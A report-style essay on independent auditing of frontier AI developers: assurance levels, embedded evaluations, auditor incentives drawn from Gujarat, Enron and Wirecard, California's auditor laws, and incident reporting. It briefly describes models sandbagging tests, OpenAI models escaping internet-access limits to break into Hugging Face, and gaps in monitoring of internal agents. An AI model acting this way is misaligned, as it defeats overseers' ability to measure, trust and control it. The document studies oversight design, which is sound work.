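The auditor also has to check whether the model deliberately underperformed on its tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models do this to avoid crossing a safety threshold. Test scores alone would make such a model look harmless, but reading its chain of thought or examining its internals may reveal the sandbagging.

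Auditors testing the safeguards need to examine the developer's monitoring of its customers as well as the model's refusals, because an attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. Auditors need generous usage limits to test the model. When they test the monitoring, the company has to treat them like any other customer, because special treatment would invalidate the test.

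Even a good test gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because a more skilled attacker may elicit worse behaviour than the testers did.

### Reporting the finding and withdrawing it

An audit report should state what the auditor examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are, and how the evidence led to the conclusion. It should also recommend repairs. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. The company could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but it could not change the conclusion.

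The finding would remain valid only while the conditions behind it stayed the same. Suppose an auditor confirms the cyber claim in March. In April the developer gives the model a tool for running programs, relaxes a filter, and starts sending some requests to a cheaper model. The audited model has not changed, but the system that customers use may now be more dangerous. Each finding should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguards, and lapse or be downgraded when one of them changes.

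Different parts of a company need checks at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the live product automatically. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, the public will rely on outdated findings.

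Test methods can also become outdated. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A recent result may therefore not be useful if it comes from running last year's cyber test on this year's model.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers four categories of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as cyber attacks and fraud. The second is unintended behaviour, such as a system deleting important files. The third is information security, including the theft of models or users' data. The fourth is harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.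 The categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The paper leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The cyber claim is about misuse, but an auditor who looked only at misuse could reach the wrong conclusion. If the company's information security is poor, criminals could steal the model and remove the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

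Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats a finding about one part as if it described the whole. This can happen when a company has dozens of models, including internal and customer-specific versions, and the auditor sees only the best-behaved one. It can also happen because safe components can form an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with an attack when other software breaks the work into many small steps.

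Audits that begin just before release have a serious gap because they don't cover a developer's earlier internal use of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer could truthfully say that it had tested a model before release even if the model had already attacked another company.

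For these reasons, the 2026 paper recommends examining a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its management, including who can stop a release and whether staff feel pressure to approve one. The case for this wider audit is strong, but there is no standard way to combine a cyber test, a security inspection and twenty staff interviews into one judgement about a company. The paper calls for research on how to do this.

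### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The table gives the access, duration and remaining assumptions for each level. The authors estimated the dates and costs in January 2026 and describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible | Estimated cost |
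|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some chain of thought, and limited internal information about one system | The company's statements are largely true | Already feasible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety cases, test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
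| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |

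The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor could test the model's cyber abilities and attack its safeguards, but would mostly have to accept the company's account of what it had done before release. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the company's tests, check that it had followed its release rules, and confirm that customers received the model the company had tested. An AAL-2 audit would catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a secret model or a long-running fraud.

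AAL-3 would reveal most concealment. A very suspicious outsider might still want AAL-4, which assumes the company will cheat if it can. The authors took this level partly from arms control and suggest it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the only level anyone had reached, and they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the obstacles first-hand but also stand to benefit from greater demand for audits.

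### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found nothing that met their full definition of frontier AI auditing. Most outside assessors had only public access, and the few who could test models beforehand rarely started more than a few weeks ahead of release. Developers took part voluntarily. The assessments were one-off, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without arranging another.

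Assessors concentrated on what models could do, especially in biology, chemistry and cyber security. They paid much less attention to how companies made decisions, and the survey found no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Some companies did not name their assessors. Where published evidence was missing, the authors relied on their own experience, so the survey may have missed confidential work.

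Practical problems further reduced the value of the tests. Assessors sometimes had only days to work. Developers changed models during the tests, which invalidated earlier results, or set usage limits so low that assessors could not finish. Under these conditions, most outsiders trying to check the cyber claim could have used only what is listed in the public-access column of the table above.

In some of the best work, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its Claude models would carry out sabotage. METR read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Tests by government institutes in the UK and the United States also found safety problems that developers addressed before release.

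### Audits carried out in 2026

In 2026, auditors began to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The first such assessment of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that an outsider with deep access can find problems a company has missed. But one person examined part of one safeguard, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's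 safety as a whole.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because the incident was so large, the investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These limits make their account of the OpenAI models' behaviour less certain.

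In a third assessment, auditors from METR and Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how it monitored its internal agents. They found that up to 25% of the traffic from agents based on GPT-5.5-class and more capable models was not monitored, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully judge how serious the gaps were, because OpenAI redacted large parts of the report.

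All three assessments went deeper into company systems than most work in 2025, but none lasted the months that AAL-2 requires. They also focused on internal agents, so they did not test a claim about a released product, such as the one in the cyber example.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers would have to give a reason for refusing access, and could redact only sensitive information. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, access and terms.

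Companies have not fully accepted these conditions. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. A month later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that both companies had tried to control what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged it approved reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI said it needed redactions to protect confidential information.

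OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements gave them less access than OpenAI had promised. One of the four, the non-profit research lab Transluce, agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project that was due to begin in early December. Its staff can examine a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

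The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is significant because the attack on Hugging Face came from models in internal testing. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Another of these projects has already led to a dispute about scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI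 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits of its work publicly, so outsiders know about the disagreement before they see any results.

More audits should follow. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

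### Mistaking a limited finding for a guarantee

Financial auditors have long had trouble with the "expectations gap." Many people believe a clean audit guarantees that a company has committed no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The same misunderstanding is likely with AI. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion in which an auditor found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" during three weeks of black-box testing. If a headline or advertisement omits the three weeks and the type of access, readers may conclude that the system cannot help with cyberattacks.

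The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, and an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer might mistakenly assume that a company with an AAL-3 audit is safer than one with an AAL-1 audit.

Besides clear reports, buyers need to know whether a finding still applies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website that would list each company's safety policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and be updated after important changes. A hospital could then check whether an auditor had confirmed the cyber claim for the version it was about to buy or for one the developer had since replaced.

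## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

A hospital that looks up an audit finding still has to decide whether to believe the auditor. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. AI has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They add that assessors may soften criticism of one model to keep access to the next.

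### What a pass is worth

Buyers learn something from an audit only if bad developers fail it. Suppose 60 of 100 developers are sound, meaning they manage their risks as well as they claim, and 40 are not. A buyer who picks one at random has a 60% chance of getting a sound one.

Suppose an auditor examines all 100 developers. It passes 57 of the 60 sound ones (95%) and 12 of the 40 unsound ones (30%), so 83% of the 69 that pass are sound. A more lenient auditor passes the same 57 sound developers but 32 of the unsound ones (80%). Only 64% of the developers that pass are then sound, compared with 60% of all developers, so buyers have learned almost nothing, although every developer has paid for an audit.

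| Audit | Sound developers that pass | Unsound developers that pass | Share of passing developers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| Lenient auditor | 57 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 64% |
| Strict auditor | 57 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 83% |
| Best result from three strict auditors | 60 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 70% |

In the last row, each developer hires three strict auditors and publishes only the most favourable report. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, an unsound developer has a 1 − 0.7³ chance of at least one pass, or about 66%. A pass is then much weaker evidence that a developer is sound, even though no auditor has lowered its standards.

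Competition between auditors can make this worse. Unsound developers prefer a lenient auditor. Sound developers will probably pass either way, so they have little reason to pay more for a strict one unless buyers know which auditors are strict.

### The Gujarat experiment

Starting in 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

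Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

They then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

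- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

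Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules made a false report of this kind about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the particle limit.

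About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts and often remained over the limits.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe response from the regulator.

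The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work, even when someone checks the readings. Without checks, an auditor can take the higher fee without doing extra work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

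In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI. The finding that the same firms behaved differently under different rules is encouraging, because frontier AI has few experienced auditors and it would be hard to replace them all with better ones.

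The back-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. An engineering college could take a second sample from the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the two readings. But two competent auditors could examine the same AI developer and honestly disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, and the developer might have changed its model between their visits. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with equal access. Until someone has done this, paying AI auditors for accuracy would mostly reward them for agreeing with each other.

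Random assignment also works better with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, in a handful of organisations with different specialities. A random draw could send experts on biological weapons to investigate deceptive models. Gujarat's auditors needed only about a day per visit, but an AI auditor may need weeks to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors on the same assignment for more than a year when they have a lot to learn about the client.

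Another difference is that Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% did not in a typical year, and the researchers suspected that the dirtiest plants were among them. If audits of AI developers are voluntary, an unsound developer can decline to be audited instead of looking for a lenient auditor.

### Enron, Wirecard and the limits of reputation

The collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in 2001 is strong evidence against relying on auditors' concern for their reputations to keep them honest. Nobody will pay for the opinion of an auditor known to be dishonest, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a great deal to lose as one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. But Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, its staff shredded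 documents as investigators closed in, and the firm did not survive the scandal.

In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The government's securities regulator appoints the board's members and approves its standards. The board registers audit firms, inspects a selection of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year. A levy on listed companies provides most of its money, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

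Congress did not change the basic arrangement, in which companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but as Duflo and colleagues note, the Act did not include this requirement.

In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can find bad work, but two decades of inspections have not eliminated it. Inspectors can also be compromised. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.

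Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. According to the *Financial Times*, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. This happened even though Germany had a public body supervising auditors. An AI auditor could miss false results in the same way if it accepts a developer's test logs without repeating any of the tests.

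### Auditors whom nobody invited

Journalists and short sellers raised the alarm about Wirecard long before its auditor did. They did not need the company's approval to start investigating, and it could not dismiss them.

Uninvited auditors have also found serious faults in AI. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing people's sex from photographs. The worst system misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within about seven months, and a follow-up study found smaller gaps between the groups.

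Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy has neglected outside auditors. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that their designs vary widely. They concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless policymakers also design institutions that let outsiders take part effectively.

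An uninvited auditor can choose questions the company would rather avoid and has no client to lose. But the face-analysis study was possible because anyone could submit photographs to the software. Uninvited auditors with only public access can usefully check the work of official auditors, especially when an official report praises a product the public can test, but they cannot replace official auditors.

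### Changing who pays and who chooses

The table compares the main remedies for an auditor's dependence on its client.

| Remedy | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The company cannot reward a kind auditor with money | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor misses an insured risk | The insurer has little reason to look for risks it does not cover |
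| Payment by the state | The auditor does not need to please companies | Officials may lack money or expertise, or want a particular result |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | There may be few suitable auditors to assign |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors cannot move straight into a job with a client | The rule excludes some of the few experts |
| Accreditation | Buyers can recognise trained auditors | A competent auditor may still be dishonest |
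| An auditor of auditors | Bad auditors risk exposure and penalties | The overseer may be weak or captured by the industry |

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they think this rule is not enough because the auditor may still hope for repeat business. They do not recommend a particular alternative because there is little evidence about which would work best. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

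The paper describes insurers as promising clients for auditors because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. However, some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. According to the paper, insurance will also probably be more useful for everyday problems in running AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An auditor working for an insurer might look closely at how often a system deletes customers' files but pay little attention to the risk of a catastrophe that no insurer could afford to cover.

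State payment needs careful design. In a model by Bova and colleagues, paying private regulators only for catching unsafe companies could backfire. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding accurate readings, whether they were good or bad for the plant.

An auditor funded entirely by charity would still depend on developers for access. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Standard contracts would at least make it harder for a company to favour auditors who ask for less access.

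The small size of the field makes other rules hard to apply. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income is a common warning sign. A firm that audited only five frontier developers and charged them equally would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work. This should not include consulting for the companies they audit.

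Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for its developers and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else. That leader might be a figurehead, so the paper suggests that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

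### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for AI auditors, with additional certificates in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited work on an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics, who often have the technical skills and no stake in an AI company.

Auditors have called for more formal rules. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. They also called for formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" accreditation. Auditors would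 benefit commercially from mandatory audits, so their support is weak evidence that such audits work. Their case for publishing findings is more persuasive, because publication would expose their own mistakes.

Auditors in Gujarat had the required degrees and certificates, but many filed false reports anyway. Accreditation is therefore not enough, and someone also has to check auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an AI version of the accounting oversight board, which would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the board's standards, but the board could pay more than a government agency and so compete for technical staff. To prevent capture, many of its members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them.

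Creating such a body would require new laws. The paper recommends that, in the meantime, AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists fund independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results. These reviews could expose careless auditors sooner, although a review funded by AI companies would have its own conflict of interest.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank launched in January 2026, is working on these problems. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper, worked at OpenAI for seven years. AVERI develops standards and tools for audits and plans some pilot audits, but does not intend to sell audits as a business. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two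 years of work.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists AVERI's funders and says that none provides a majority of its money. They include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder; Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI; the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and would benefit if audits became common; and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. Publishing this list lets readers judge AVERI's independence, and AVERI wants auditors to be open in the same way.

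### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that adopt parts of this programme. The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that, for example, mislead it or have serious conflicts of interest.

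The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. It does not stop a company from choosing the organisation it expects to be most lenient. The scheme is voluntary, so a company can also choose not to hire one.

Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but the law does not require these reports to include audit findings. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An earlier draft would have protected developers of certified systems from civil lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*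 (2025). That protection would have given developers a strong incentive to seek lenient certification.

Fathom, which funds AVERI, was the source of the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Several people at Fathom and AVERI also worked together on the January auditing paper. The paper, the think tank and the bill should therefore not count as three independent endorsements of the same ideas, though this overlap does not make the ideas wrong.

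The second law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid financial and business ties that could impair their judgement, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

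Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency's regulations or the general rules on independence prevent it.

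The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that supervision under an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees will go towards the cost, which gives the state some protection from budget cuts but makes the supervisor partly dependent on fees from the auditors it supervises.

The two laws address auditors' competence and some obvious conflicts of interest, but they lack the main parts of the Gujarat reform: random assignment, pooled fees and routine back-checks. They also create no general duty to have an audit. By contrast, a July 2026 Illinois law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop reports.

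### An accord without a definition

Under a White House accord, leading AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that had helped design its safeguards, and both could say they had kept their promise.

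Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring her firm business and could exclude cheaper competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because the strict and lenient auditors in the numerical example would both satisfy a promise to hire an outside auditor, even though a pass from the lenient one would be worth very little.

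The companies' deadline for hiring auditors also falls a year before California's deadline for deciding who qualifies as an independent verification organisation.

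## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

Auditors spend only weeks with a developer. Many failures happen at other times, and often only the developer knows about them. If the developer shares what went wrong, others can check their own systems for the same weakness. An incident here is an event in which an AI system's undesired or unexpected behaviour causes or could have caused harm. An incident that causes no harm is a near miss.

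### Why developers stay silent

Suppose two companies have each had an incident and must decide whether to share a report of it. Each shared report gives both companies lessons worth 2. The company that wrote it benefits because outsiders study the report and suggest fixes. But that company also loses 3 in reputation, because customers hear about its failure and not its rival's.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
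|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If both share, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. But A gains more by staying silent, whatever B does. If B shares, A gets 2 by staying silent instead of 1 by sharing, and if B stays silent, A gets 0 instead of −1. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and gain nothing.

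If a confidential channel passes on the lessons without naming the company, the harm to the company's reputation falls to 1. A's payoff from sharing is then 3, compared with 2 for keeping quiet, if B shares, and 1 compared with 0 if B keeps quiet. Sharing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, even if no law requires it.

In this game, a company shares a report only if the cost of sharing is below 2, which is what the report is worth to the company itself. The report is worth 4 to the two companies together. When the cost is between 2 and 4, neither company shares, even though both would be better off if they both did.

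Real companies also consider competition and the risk of exposure. A company in a close race may be less willing to share an incident because its rival could learn from the report. But someone else may expose the failure. If a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of coming out, and the company would then lose 6, the average loss from silence is 1.5. A public report that loses the company 3 is then the better choice if it also brings benefits worth more than 1.5.

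### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA had aviation expertise but no power over pilots, so it began collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

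A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may call the sender for details. They remove anything that identifies the sender, warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. The FAA is not allowed to use a report to punish its sender. If it learns of the violation in another way, it will usually waive the penalty if the violation was accidental and the sender reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

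The system has collected more than two million reports, so people will describe their own mistakes if they believe it is safe. The reports cannot show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people make it without reporting it.

An AI version would face several problems that NASA does not:

- **Few companies.** Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a useful description of an incident may reveal which one had it.
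- **Who reports.** Pilots report as individuals, but an AI company usually controls the records of an incident and an employee who shares them may need legal protection as a whistleblower.
- **Little to waive.** Pilots value the waiver because the FAA can suspend their licences. A promise of leniency means less to a company that no regulator is likely to punish.
- **Unnoticed failures.** A pilot usually realises that the aircraft nearly hit a ridge. A developer that runs thousands of AI agents at once may not notice what one of them has done.

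Lessons may also transfer less well between AI companies than between airlines, because airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, while each AI company trains its own models. But AI companies test models in similar ways and use some of the same outside software, so one company's failure can still be a useful warning to another.

### Designing a scheme for AI

A scheme that covers only incidents with serious harm is easy to apply, but it would have excluded United's near miss in 1974. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would include events that are likely to change what governments or the public know about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. Because such a broad definition could produce many trivial reports, they would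 ask for little information about most events and require longer forms only for a narrower group. They would also let an agency revise the definition, since some failures will become so familiar that further reports add nothing.

An incident-reporting scheme should accept reports from developers, organisations that use AI systems, and victims, even if only developers have a legal duty to report. Developers are the obvious source because they have the logs, but a hospital that uses an AI system, or the victim of an AI-run cyber attack, may see harm that the developer never hears about.

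Short reporting deadlines help others protect themselves, but they produce incomplete reports and take staff away from fixing the problem. A sensible compromise is a brief notice within days and a full report later. The law also has to specify when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the developer discovers the incident, a developer that monitors its systems poorly gets more time.

A regulator can order a repair, but companies will be less frank with it than with a neutral body like NASA. Aviation uses both, with accidents going to official investigators and confidential reports of less serious events going to NASA. Whoever receives the reports also needs staff who can understand them. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports do little good if they stay inside a state agency with limited authority, and they want states to pass important findings to the federal government and to allies.

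The public needs to know at least what kinds of incident occur, how often companies report them and what others can learn from them. Details of a flaw should stay confidential until it is fixed. Whether to name the companies is harder to decide. Naming them helps buyers tell careful developers from careless ones, but it also exposes companies to the reputational damage that deters them from reporting. For near misses, publishing the lessons is probably more useful than publishing the names. When an incident has harmed someone, at least the victim needs to know who was responsible.

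Protection for those who report incidents should cover only the act of reporting, so that a company can still be sued over the harm it reports. The duty to report must also not discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it has a reason to assess less.

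### The AI Incident Database

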